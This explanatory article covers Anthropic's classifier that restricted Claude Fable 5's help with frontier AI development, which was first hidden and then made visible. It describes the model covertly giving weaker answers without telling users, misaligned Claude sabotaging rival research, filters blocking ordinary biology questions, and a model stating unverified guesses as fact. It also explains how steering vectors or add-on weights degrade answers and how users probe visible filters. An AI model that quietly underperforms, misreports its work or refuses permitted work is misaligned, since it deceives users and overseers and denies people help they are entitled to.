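# Restricting AI models' help with AI research as a way to slow the spread of capabilities

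## What it means to restrict a model's help with AI research

AI developers now use AI models to build the next ones. The models write training code, run experiments and diagnose faults, which only engineers did a few years ago. Anyone with an account can buy much of the same help, and buyers may include a competitor or a laboratory in a rival state. An assistance restriction is a rule or technical filter that stops or weakens a model's help with frontier AI research. This research advances the most capable general-purpose models and includes work on large-scale training methods, training infrastructure and AI chip design. The usual purpose of a restriction is to slow capability proliferation, which is when more developers and states gain the ability to build or run highly capable AI.

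The idea resembles older rules in export law that limit the transfer of know-how, meaning the knowledge needed to make or do something, whether it is written down or held as practical skill. The legal term for much of this knowledge is "technology". In the United States, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country is a "deemed export", which counts as an export to that person's country.

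### How developers build a frontier model

Developers start building a model by collecting text, images and other material from across the internet, removing duplicates and harmful content, and putting the rest into a form the model can learn from. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine the strength of the connections in a network. In pretraining, the model processes billions or trillions of examples from this data, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

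Pretraining produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialized for any particular task. In post-training, developers specialize it by training it further on chosen examples or by using reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good outputs and penalties for bad ones. Recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

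Both stages depend on infrastructure, the software that splits one training run across thousands of chips, keeps them synchronized and recovers from faults. They also depend on the chips themselves, whose design and manufacture are separate industries. Assembling all this from scratch for a leading system costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

*When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 Anthropic essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, divides the work of AI development into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next. By May 2026, Anthropic's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase. They could execute a well-specified experiment as well as skilled people or better, but were much weaker at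 choosing goals.

One test that Anthropic repeats with each release illustrates this kind of work. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 averaged about three times the starting speed, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach four times. The multiple depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so it is a poor guide to how much faster a real training run would go, but it is useful for comparing models with each other or with a person on the same task. Anthropic later discovered that its earlier runs had used different processors, and repeated the test on fixed hardware. The gap between the two models remained. Anthropic's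 *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 gives 3.95 times for Opus 4, 60.81 for Mythos Preview and 69.61 for Mythos 5.

Results were worse on less tidy work. Anthropic reviewed 886 everyday uses of a nearly final Mythos 5 by its own staff and found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact. In one, it said a software release was healthy after checking for only one kind of error. The company concluded in June that the model was not close to replacing its researchers, especially the senior ones. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that by August the company was seeing signs of acceleration in its models' ability to do research and development on their own. The endpoint of this trend would be automated AI research, in which AI models do most of the research and engineering with little human labour.

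### The chain of reasoning

The case for an assistance restriction has four links:

1. AI models speed up AI research.
2. Wider access to the models spreads that speed-up to more developers.
3. Limiting access slows the developers who lose it.
4. People use the time gained to build safeguards and to adapt laws and institutions.

Any of these can fail while the others hold, and different evidence bears on each.

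Anthropic put a filter on Claude Fable 5 on the premise that models speed up research. Its original wording, quoted in Willison's *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (2026), opened with "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". Timed trials, staff surveys and the rate at which successive models improve can all test this premise, though none does so cleanly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, objected to Anthropic's use of a staff survey because people give poorly calibrated answers to such questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) also faults the company for overlooking a large acceleration short of full automation. This second objection matters because the argument for restricting help requires only that models speed up research, and a model that could never run a laboratory might still save one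 several months.

Restricting a model's help would do little to slow AI research if the bottleneck is elsewhere. If researchers with good ideas are waiting for chips to run large experiments, faster coding gains them little. Scher (2026) notes in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that nobody has publicly established how far computing power limits frontier research. At Anthropic, human review of the code its models write has already become a smaller bottleneck.

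Whether access spreads the speed-up depends on who the users are and what else they own. In February 2026 Anthropic expected major technology companies, in some cases including other frontier developers, to make substantial use of its best model. Such companies already have the chips and the data. A user without a large cluster cannot train a frontier model, but may still discover something useful to those who can. Scher cites a finding that about half the algorithmic innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. Usage records are the evidence to check. If they show that the people able to do frontier work rarely use the model, or prefer their own, then access is not spreading the speed-up.

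Limiting access slows someone only if they have no good substitute. Leakage is restricted help or knowledge reaching the restricted party by another route, such as another company's model, a disguised request, a stolen copy, or distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way on as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Open-weight models are another route, since anyone can download their trained parameters and run them outside the developer's control. If any available substitute is as good as the restricted model, the restriction causes no delay. If the best substitute trails by some months, the restriction can still slow people down, but by roughly that many months at most.

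The last link depends on what people do with the extra time, which no test of a model can settle. Safety budgets, published research and the dates of new laws would show whether anybody used it. Favaro and Clark think an effective slowdown would probably be good, but warn that one which merely lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. But even a short delay has value if it postpones something permanent. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, rates continued algorithmic progress and the release of catastrophically dangerous models as almost impossible to reverse. Barnett's category of dangerous models includes those that could substantially help to develop a directly harmful successor.

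### Anthropic's "acceleration dynamics"

Section 6.1 of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says that by building powerful models, the company may enable other developers to build theirs sooner. They may distil Anthropic's models, which its terms of service forbid, study them to learn how to improve their own, or obtain leaked intellectual property. Anthropic's commercial success may also attract investment to the whole field, while its reservations of computing capacity lead suppliers to provide more. So even if Anthropic kept the direct risks of its own models low, it might help developers with weaker safeguards build similar models sooner.

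Anthropic's list omits direct help, in which a rival's engineers ask Claude to write their training code. Yet in June, in the system card for Fable 5, Anthropic gave section 6.1 as the motive for a safeguard against this kind of help.

The company took no position on whether acceleration is bad overall. In a footnote, it listed ways acceleration could raise the risks from AI. Researchers would have less time to study systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet dangerous. Developers would have fewer rounds of trial and error on their safety practices, and the rest of the world would have less opportunity to understand AI, adapt to it or regulate it.

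Faster progress could also lower the risks by preserving democracies' lead over authoritarian regimes. Anthropic added two less familiar arguments. The first is that faster progress makes very advanced AI more likely to come from methods like today's, which the company thinks tend to avoid the kind of training that would most increase the risk of dangerous goals. The second is that faster progress makes such AI more likely to arrive before hardware is as plentiful as it could be. If chips were already abundant, the final stage of progress could be even faster and upset the balance of power more severely.

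These considerations support different policies on restricting assistance. The argument from the democracies' lead supports withholding help from developers in authoritarian states, but not from a competitor in California. The argument from hardware counts against slowing anyone's research while the chip factories keep running. Anthropic did not try to work out their net effect, and described the effects of acceleration as "inherently difficult to quantify or analyze".

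### Three aims behind a restriction

Slowing the frontier means delaying the most capable models anywhere, including the restricting party's own. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a draft treaty with this aim. The treaty would restrict research in every signatory country into training methods that significantly raise general capabilities or drastically cut the computing they need. A company acting alone can do much less. Favaro and Clark concede that if one laboratory paused, the main result would be that another took the lead.

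The argument for slowing developers behind the frontier, which leaves the leader free to continue, is about safeguards. Anthropic argues in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that illicitly copied models are unlikely to keep the protections that stop people from using the originals for biological weapons or cyberattacks. Restrictions on distillation mostly serve to slow developers behind the frontier. Distillation requires an existing teacher model, so it can bring others closer to the frontier but cannot advance it by itself.

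A developer may also restrict this help to keep a commercial lead, a motive that requires no theory of risk. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, summarised the June restriction as Anthropic not wanting its rivals to use the model for machine learning relevant to frontier training. Anthropic argued in February that staying among the most capable developers lets it make safety practices cheap enough for others to adopt and earns it credibility with policymakers. On that view, a commercial lead is a means to a safer outcome, so outsiders would find it very hard to separate the two motives.

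The stated purpose of a restriction may not settle the matter either. In the June system card, Anthropic described a concern about the overall pace of AI development, then in the next sentence narrowed it to other developers who lack commensurate safeguards. The restricting developer's own behaviour is better evidence. If it denies others its model's help but keeps using that help in-house at full speed, it is not slowing the frontier, unless a rival was about to overtake it. Exemptions are also evidence, because a developer trying to protect safeguards has no reason to shut out a competitor whose safeguards are just as strong, while one trying to protect revenue has a strong reason to do so.

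### Where a restriction can act

The broadest controls apply to researchers. Governments can forbid certain work, interview the people able to do it, or use deemed-export rules to limit what foreign colleagues may learn. Scher estimates that there are plausibly thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers, few enough that monitoring them is conceivable. Barnett points out that restrictions on human researchers become far less effective if AI systems can automate the research.

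Controls on published research, such as review before publication, restrict the ideas themselves. They have to work the first time, because nobody can withdraw a training method once other laboratories have read about it and tried it.

A developer can restrict how its model is used only while it controls the weights. If it keeps them on its own servers, it can set terms, refuse customers and inspect requests. If it publishes the weights or someone steals them, it can't do any of this for people running their own copies. The files are small, around one terabyte for the leading open-weight models, according to Barnett. A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

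A developer can restrict by contract what customers do with a model. Anthropic's terms of service prohibit using Claude to develop competing models, but such terms are least effective against the customers most willing to break them. A developer can also restrict who gets an account. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it offered the model only to vetted partners and gave the general public Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards. Vetting fails when users lie about who they are or borrow the account of someone who would pass.

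The narrowest control applies to individual requests. A classifier, a separate model, reads requests or answers and flags those in a restricted category. The developer can then refuse, or use a fallback, which passes the request to a weaker model. A false positive, where the classifier flags a permitted request by mistake, hinders an ordinary researcher. A fallback hinders that researcher less than a refusal would, but it also gives some help to the people the restriction is meant to stop. When Fable 5 was released, the fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, which averaged a 32.64-fold speed-up on Anthropic's training-code test, a little under half the figure for Mythos 5.

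## Anthropic's safeguard against frontier model development in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a restriction on helping with frontier model development, and users could not see when it was operating. After an outcry, Anthropic abandoned the secrecy within two days, but it kept the restriction and later extended it to newer models. Because the company tried both a hidden and a visible limit within a week and explained the switch, the case allows an unusually direct comparison of the two.

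### What Anthropic disclosed at launch

Anthropic's launch post described new classifiers in three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. When a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 would answer in place of Fable 5, and the user would see a notice. In the company's early data, fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback. Anthropic later added notices to the post about the model's suspension and return, but did not add a fourth area to the list.

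Anthropic disclosed a fourth area only in section 1.5 of the 319-page system card. It called this area "frontier LLM development" (LLM stands for large language model) and gave three examples: building pretraining pipelines (the software that prepares data and feeds it to a model during pretraining), distributed training infrastructure, and the design of accelerators (AI chips). In the original passage, which Willison copied out the next day, Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but less well, rather than fall back to another model.

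### How the hidden limit worked

A user who gets a refusal or a visible fallback knows that the main model has not answered, but under the hidden limit, a flagged request still got a worse answer under Fable 5's name. Anthropic named three methods as examples and did not describe how it applied them, though all three are standard techniques whose general workings are well known.

In prompt modification, the developer's system changes a request before the model receives it. The system can add an instruction, such as to keep the advice general, or it can cut or reword part of the request. The user sees only the original wording and the answer. The model's capabilities don't change, so this method works only as well as the model follows the added instruction.

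Steering vectors change the model's internal calculations. As a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers that represents the text at that stage. Researchers can find a direction within these numbers that corresponds to a concept or a kind of behaviour, often by running the model on two contrasting sets of text and subtracting the average numbers for one set from the average for the other. If *h* is the list at one layer and *v* is the direction, the system replaces *h* with *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength and sign of the change. A small α may have no noticeable effect, while a large one tends to damage the whole answer, including parts unrelated to the concept.

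Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (PEFT) trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. In a widely used form, the model calculates with *W* + *BA*, where *W* is a large table of original weights and *B* and *A* are much thinner tables of new ones. If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers, while a *B* with 16 columns and an *A* with 16 rows hold 320,000 in total. A developer could train an add-on of this size to make the model give weaker answers about training infrastructure, keep it ready on the server and apply it only to flagged requests.

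The passage gave no figure for how much weaker the answers would be. Critics called the safeguard sabotage, which suggests planted errors, whereas Anthropic wrote only of limiting the model's effectiveness. But a user who receives slow training code cannot easily tell whether the model left out an optimisation, made an honest mistake or followed a hidden instruction.

### Welfare concerns about the hidden version

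Anthropic also assesses "model welfare", the possibility that a model has experiences or preferences that deserve moral weight. Section 7.6 of the card covers two welfare concerns about the hidden limit, which Anthropic calls a "competitive use" safeguard in that section.

Early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated failures in Mythos 5's reasoning, and the model then showed what looked like distress. Anthropic compared this to "answer thrashing", a pattern it had documented in Claude Mythos Preview. It then tracked outward signs of distress and the readings of internal probes, which are detectors for a particular state in the model's internal numbers. The version it launched showed no more apparent distress than the model without the safeguard.

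Anthropic also considered whether the limit went against the model's preferences. It gave Claude models internal documents about the safeguard and interviewed them, both manually and with automated tools. Mythos 5's answers included various objections, and according to Anthropic the central ones were resolved by launch. The model's answers favoured the later, visible version over the hidden one, but still included some concerns.

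It is hard to know how much weight to give the interviews, and Mythos 5 itself repeatedly asked Anthropic to check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states. The reasoning failures are easier to interpret, and they matter whether or not the model has any welfare. They show that trying to weaken a model on one subject can disrupt its reasoning in unintended ways.

### How many requests it affected

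Anthropic estimated that the hidden limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If traffic means requests, the limit would affect about three in every 10,000.

This average could hide a large effect on a few customers. If all the affected requests came from organisations that together sent 0.1% of the traffic, the limit would have affected 30% of their requests. If those organisations sent 1% of the traffic, it would have affected 3%. Anthropic did not publish the affected organisations' share of traffic.

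Nobody outside the company could check the estimate either. In *Fable 5 Considered Harmful*, the blogger mkotlikov pointed out that Anthropic had defined frontier LLM development, trained the classifier and produced the estimate, while customers could not see when the safeguard acted and so could not count the cases themselves. The objection is sound, but it does not show that the estimate was wrong.

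When Anthropic revised the card on 11 June, it removed both numbers. In the revised section 1.5, it says only that the classifiers "should not impact the vast majority of AI development or research". The old estimate was for a narrower filter, so it does not apply to the new one. Anthropic told Fortune that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, which suggests that the visible filter affected more requests than the hidden one, at least at first.

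Anthropic has since given a rough indication of the safeguard's accuracy. *Refusals and fallback*, its guide for software developers, lists frontier LLM development among the categories with "low volumes of false positives" as of September 2026. This doesn't necessarily mean a low error rate, because a category that covers few requests will produce few mistakes in total even if a large share of its flags are wrong. A help page for ordinary users lists the category among those with the lowest false positive rates, but neither source gives a number.

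### Why Anthropic hid the limit

Anthropic explained why it had made the safeguard invisible in a statement from ClaudeDevs, its social media account for developers. Willison (2026) reproduced the statement in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because users can probe it, and that building one takes time. It said an invisible safeguard can be narrower, which let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

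Suppose a laboratory wants help with the software for a training cluster. If the limit is visible, the laboratory can try many wordings of its request, see at once which ones get through, and refine those until it has one that works reliably. With a hidden limit, however, the model answers every version, and the laboratory has to judge whether each answer is as good as Fable 5 could have made it. Judging this is slow and requires expertise, and it is especially hard for people who have never seen the model's unrestricted work on the subject.

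The filter also catches more innocent requests when its boundary is visible. Outsiders who can find the boundary might disguise restricted requests so that they fall just outside it, so the developer has to include a margin around the restricted subject. Ordinary requests within that margin become false positives. The developer can use a much smaller margin if the boundary is hidden.

The argument is weaker for frontier AI research than for many other subjects because so much of this work produces measurable results. A laboratory could ask both Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 to speed up the same training code, then time the two versions. If Fable 5, normally the much stronger model, did no better, the laboratory would have good reason to suspect the filter. It would also know to look for the filter, since Anthropic had announced it in the card. Keeping individual decisions secret would have made this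 testing slower and more expensive, but it probably would not have stopped a determined rival.

Anthropic did not use hidden limits for cyberattacks or biological weapons, although a failure there could cause more immediate harm. It had spent months strengthening its classifiers for those subjects. Testers in an outside bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a general method of getting past the safeguards. The hidden limit therefore looks like a shortcut to an earlier release, and Anthropic described it that way too.

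### Why Anthropic gave way

Critics mainly objected that a hidden limit makes every answer suspect. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that they thought it broke a basic expectation that a tool either does what the user asks or notifies the user that it won't. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, as calling a model "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less capable without notice.

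Even if the filter affected only 0.03% of traffic, far more users had a reason to distrust Fable 5. A researcher working on a small model for a university project may be well outside the restricted category but has no way of knowing that. When Fable 5 gives this researcher a poor answer, the cause could be an ordinary error or a false positive from the filter. Checking means repeating the work with another model or by hand, which removes much of the benefit of using Fable 5.

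Secrecy also prevents users from reporting mistaken flags, because they can't see them. Anthropic now asks users for these reports. A hidden filter might have had fewer false positives at launch, but its developer would have had more trouble finding and fixing those that remained.

The hidden safeguard also complicated section 2.4.3.1 of the card, where Anthropic considers the danger that a misaligned Claude might undermine research inside other large AI developers. The first version of that section needed a footnote about the alignment of models with the safeguard, and Anthropic removed the footnote once the safeguard had changed. A model that quietly underperforms on a competitor's research looks much the same whether or not its developer intended this, so a developer that builds in such behaviour makes it harder for customers to recognise the unintended kind.

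Open-source researchers protested, as did AI safety experts who usually side with Anthropic. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* accepted Anthropic's right to impose filters that frustrate users, but called this passage "the damaging part of the safety story". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, thought it would strengthen the claim that AI companies use safety to excuse monopoly. Users had also complained earlier that year about unannounced changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool.

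On 10 June, the day after the launch, Anthropic announced that it would make the safeguard visible. A spokesperson apologised and said, "We made the wrong tradeoff". In the ClaudeDevs statement, the company conceded that users should be able to see what safeguards it has in place, and why. It did not say the hidden version had failed technically. The most likely reason for the quick reversal is that the protest threatened trust in the whole product when the company had just filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

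Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but would have preferred the company to drop the whole category.

### How the visible version works

Classifiers check every request to a Fable model. They read everything the model reads, including the user's latest message, files, web search results and stored memory. Anthropic's current help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, warns that content the user did not type can therefore cause a block.

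In the web, desktop and mobile apps, a flagged request goes automatically to an Opus model. The user sees a notice, and the answer shows which model wrote it. The conversation then stays with Opus until the user switches back. The original request is still in the conversation and may trigger another fallback, so Anthropic suggests editing it before switching back. If the user turns off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation, and the user can reword it or send it to a weaker model.

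Companies that build Claude into their own software use Anthropic's programming interface, or API, where fallback is not automatic. The sequence for a flagged request is as follows:

1. The API returns a normal response marked as a refusal, with the category "frontier_llm" and a short explanation.
2. The customer's software can show the refusal to its user or resend the request to another Claude model.
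3. If the customer has opted in beforehand, Anthropic's servers resend the request themselves, either to the model Anthropic recommends or to one of up to three that the customer has chosen.
4. The response names the model that answered and marks the point where one model took over from another.
5. For about an hour, the servers may send later requests in the same conversation straight to the fallback model.

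A classifier can also flag an exchange after Fable 5 has started to answer. If the customer is receiving the text as the model produces it and has opted in to automatic fallback, the customer keeps the partial answer and the fallback model continues from there.

The category label partly addresses mkotlikov's objection. Customers can now see which of their own requests Anthropic flags as frontier LLM development, but they still cannot see how many it flags across all customers or the exact definition the classifier applies.

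The label also gives anyone probing the classifier the clear signal that Anthropic wanted to avoid. As one countermeasure, Anthropic bills flagged requests in this category even when the classifier stops them before any output, in order "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), 100,000 probes of 1,000 tokens each would cost $1,000, which a well-funded laboratory could easily afford. Limits on how many requests an account can send are probably a greater obstacle, as is Anthropic's practice of keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models for 30 days, which helps it detect attacks spread over many requests. A researcher whose request the classifier flags by mistake pays the same charge, plus the cost of the fallback answer.

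How much a flagged user loses depends on the task. On the hardest part of FrontierCode, a test Cognition built from real changes to open-source software, Fable 5 passed 30.2% of tasks and Opus 4.8 passed 14.5%. The gap was smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line work. Mythos 5 scored 88%, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and Fable 5 scored 84.3% with Opus 4.8 taking over in 20.9% of its attempts. Anthropic did not break those takeovers down by category, so it is unclear how often the frontier filter acts on such work. The scores suggest that falling back to Opus 4.8 reduces performance only a little on routine engineering but much more on the hardest problems.

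### Whom the filter is meant to stop

Anthropic has given different accounts of the safeguard's purpose. In section 1.5 of the card, the concern is developers that lack equivalent safeguards. The guide for software developers defines the category by a commercial rule, the ban on using Claude to develop competing models. In a statement to Fortune, reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), a spokesperson said that the United States and its allies have an advantage in advanced chips and the software that runs them, and that the safeguards keep Claude from eroding that advantage, "by optimizing chips developed by those adversaries, for example".

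The current examples fit the national-security account better than the original ones. The help page lists distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and "kernel development for certain non-standard chips". A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Good kernels let a training run use more of the chip's power. A developer that cannot buy the usual chips needs new kernels for the ones it can get, so a filter on this work would most hinder laboratories under export controls. But Anthropic does not name the chips, and a start-up in an allied country with its own chip design might need the same help. Anthropic no longer lists pretraining pipelines, but it does not describe either list as complete, so it may still restrict them.

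The filter acts mainly on the content of a request, so it can flag a company with strong safeguards as readily as one with none. Anthropic has begun to consider who is asking, at least on its Opus models, where it says it is "factoring in a range of account trust signals". Cybersecurity and life sciences organisations can also apply for fewer restrictions through its verification programmes, but the help pages describe no such programme for AI researchers.

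Jeremy Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, argued for almost the reverse policy, in which Anthropic would not use its best model for frontier research but everyone else would have access to it. He reasoned that the leader's own work is what moves the frontier. His proposal would slow the frontier only until someone else used the model to overtake Anthropic, but it does address the safeguard's main omission, which is that it places no limit on Anthropic's own researchers.

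### Which later models carry it

A US government order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline later in June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*. The safeguard remained in place, and Anthropic's help pages now list it for three Fable models and one Opus model.

| Model | Filter on frontier LLM development | What answers a flagged request |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, first version | Hidden | Fable 5, with reduced effectiveness |
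| Fable 5, after the June revision | Visible | Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | None | Not applicable |
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, current version | Visible | Opus 5 |
| Opus 5.5 | Visible | Opus 5 |

Opus 5 is the exception because it does not fall back to another model on questions about frontier LLM development, according to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. When Anthropic released Opus 5 in July, its safeguards were similar to those of Opus 4.8 except for stronger ones in cybersecurity, according to Fortune's *Anthropic debuts Claude Opus 5* (2026). The help page describes the classifiers on the newer Opus 5.5 as similar to those on the Fable models.

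In the executive summary of the September system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic gives biology and cybersecurity as examples of restricted areas but does not mention AI development. The summary of the June card also left out AI development, even though section 1.5 described the filter in detail. The help pages are clearer than these summaries about which models have the filter. Anthropic's cheaper Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 models also carry safety classifiers, but the guide for software developers lists the categories for all models together without specifying whether the frontier category applies to these two.

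According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, Mythos 5 does not include the classifiers that can decline requests to Fable 5. Anthropic instead controls who gets an account. A partner that also develops AI models would still have to obey the contract, but these classifiers would not block its engineers' requests for help.

Because the fallback has changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, flagged users now get better help than they did in June. Anyone can also ask Opus 5 directly about training infrastructure, without this filter. If Anthropic keeps to this pattern, it will restrict only its strongest help, and the level available without restriction will rise as new models come out. The filter currently starts to apply at a capability level somewhere between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Anthropic says it matches safeguards to each model's capabilities, but the help pages give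 no test score or other threshold for this filter.

Anthropic made the opposite change for distillation. At launch, flagged distillation requests fell back to Opus 4.8, but Anthropic now blocks attempts to extract a model's reasoning and offers no fallback. A weaker model's answers are still useful training material for someone who wants to copy Claude, whereas falling back from Fable to Opus does reduce the help an engineer gets with a training cluster.

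### Comparable limits at other developers

Anthropic told Fortune that bans on using a model to create competing systems are standard across the industry. But a company can have a contractual ban without a technical filter, or the reverse. Understanding AI judged in June that Fable 5's safety filters as a whole were "almost certainly stricter" than those of any other frontier model. That comparison covered all subjects, and its example was a basic question about protein.

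OpenAI limits access to some models without giving its reasons. In *5.6 pro model has been automatically downgraded*, a thread on the company's forum, a user complained that the service was sending requests for a stronger model to a weaker one. A reply that appears to come from OpenAI's support staff said that access to certain models may be temporarily limited "based on account activity", even for paying subscribers, and that the company could not give details of the checks. As with the first version of Anthropic's safeguard, users cannot learn exactly what led to the limit. But the reply does not mention AI research, and the checks it describes concern the behaviour of an account, not the subject of a request. The thread is evidence that undisclosed limits exist elsewhere, but it does not show whether OpenAI, Google or any other developer filters requests for help with building frontier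 models.

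## Effects on researchers outside the restricting company

A filter on frontier AI research also affects people who are not building frontier models, because much of their work uses the same code. A large laboratory that loses Fable 5's help can use its own models, but a university group or small non-profit usually depends on commercial ones. Most of the harm critics described in June 2026 was a prediction about the hidden version of the safeguard, made within a day or two of the launch. Users have since documented many mistaken blocks, but most came from the separate biology filter.

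### Academic groups and open-model developers

Suppose a university group is testing whether a new training method helps small language models learn faster. It trains a one-billion-parameter model on 16 chips, so it needs code that divides the data among the chips and combines their results after every step. A frontier laboratory needs the same kind of code. mkotlikov argued that a classifier cannot determine the size of a project from such code alone.

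Anthropic's classifiers can sometimes detect a project's size, because they read a user's files, and a configuration file often states the number of chips. But a rival could ask for help with a small version and enlarge it later, so a developer that wants a robust filter can't rely on the stated size. Some small projects will therefore trigger the filter.

The closest thing to a documented case is a comment under *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026), an essay posted the day after the launch. The commenter was checking possibly incorrect mathematics in a published machine-learning preprint and had asked the model to try to fix it when the service switched to Opus 4.8. The comment does not give the preprint's subject or the flag's category, so a different filter could have caused the switch. The commenter thought the quality of the work was still high.

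Nathan Lambert, who recently led work on open models at the research institute AI2, objected to losing the best tools for that work. In the Interconnects essay, Lambert conceded that the safeguard would affect few users, but argued that these few help the public understand AI outside the frontier laboratories, and that this makes the technology safer. Lambert wrote, "I personally cannot trust the best AI model in the world" to help build models, and asked why Anthropic had not used a visible classifier instead. When Anthropic switched to one, Lambert praised the speed of the change but said it did not fully restore trust.

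The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5* quotes Will Brown of Prime Intellect, an open-source start-up, as saying that Anthropic seemed to be telling the public, "We don't trust anybody else to do AI research." Making the restrictions visible does not address this objection.

When the filter flags open-model developers, it may be working as intended. A team that trains an open-weight model to compete with the best is doing frontier development by any ordinary definition, and once it publishes the weights, it cannot enforce safeguards on other people's copies. By Anthropic's stated reasoning, the filter is meant to slow such a team down. Mowshowitz considers it legitimate for Anthropic to keep others from using its model this way, even if the motive is partly competitive. A more precise classifier would not settle the disagreement over whether the world is better off with strong open models.

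The restriction may also have encouraged the work it was meant to slow. Lambert reported that it had made colleagues who build open models more determined. His report is evidence of how they felt in June, but not of what they have built since.

### Scientists who train models for biology and medicine

Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, worried about how the restrictions would affect applied research. Goldman quotes his parody of Fable 5, in which the model tells an Alzheimer's researcher that it is "becoming a bit dumb when it comes to the AI part". Neyshabur argued that concentrating these capabilities in a few hands slows science and is bad for humanity overall.

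A team might train a model on millions of protein sequences to predict which mutations make a protein unstable. The frontier filter could block the project because its training code would look much like a language model's, and a biology filter could block it because of its data. Anthropic's frontier category covers language models, so the project should be exempt from that filter if the classifier classifies it correctly. There is no documented case of the frontier filter stopping medical research.

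The biology filter did stop such work. The software engineer Addy Osmani reported that when Fable 5 was asked for a statistics calculator for phase II and III clinical trial data, it passed the request to Opus.

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement* describes a more systematic test from June, which used the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects from MMLU, a standard set of multiple-choice exam questions. Fable 5's classifiers blocked 43 of the 120 questions, while Opus 4.8 answered all of them.

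| Subject | Blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The filter blocked school biology questions more often than virology questions, which it had more reason to restrict. One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. When the filter blocked a question, the coding tool used for the test returned an error that could halt a larger automated job.

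The test provides useful evidence about biology but almost none about the frontier filter, because it included no questions on machine learning. None of the 45 questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics were blocked, but with so few questions, the true rate of blocking could still be as high as about 6%.

### Independent evaluators

Understanding AI reported a fear that the restriction would stop academics from benchmarking Fable 5. Evaluators could still test it, but their scores became harder to interpret because Opus 4.8 answered some of the questions instead. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, recorded this fallback on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* reports a rate of 9% on one difficult exam.

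According to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, evaluators had to choose between a "pure" score that tried to exclude Opus 4.8's influence and a "practical" one that counted refusals and fallbacks. Artificial Analysis chose the practical score, which shows what a paying customer would get but understates the underlying model's ability wherever Opus is weaker. Evaluators could not avoid the problem by testing Mythos 5, because Anthropic had not released it to the public.

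The filter matters most for tests of how well models do AI research. An evaluator might give Fable 5 the software for a training cluster and measure how much the model can speed it up. If the filter sends the request to Opus, the result measures Opus's ability instead of Fable 5's. Anthropic justified the filter by citing its models' growing ability to do this work, and the filter makes that claim harder for outsiders to check. METR tested Mythos 5 before its release and reached conclusions consistent with Anthropic's, but evaluators without that kind of access have to work through the filter.

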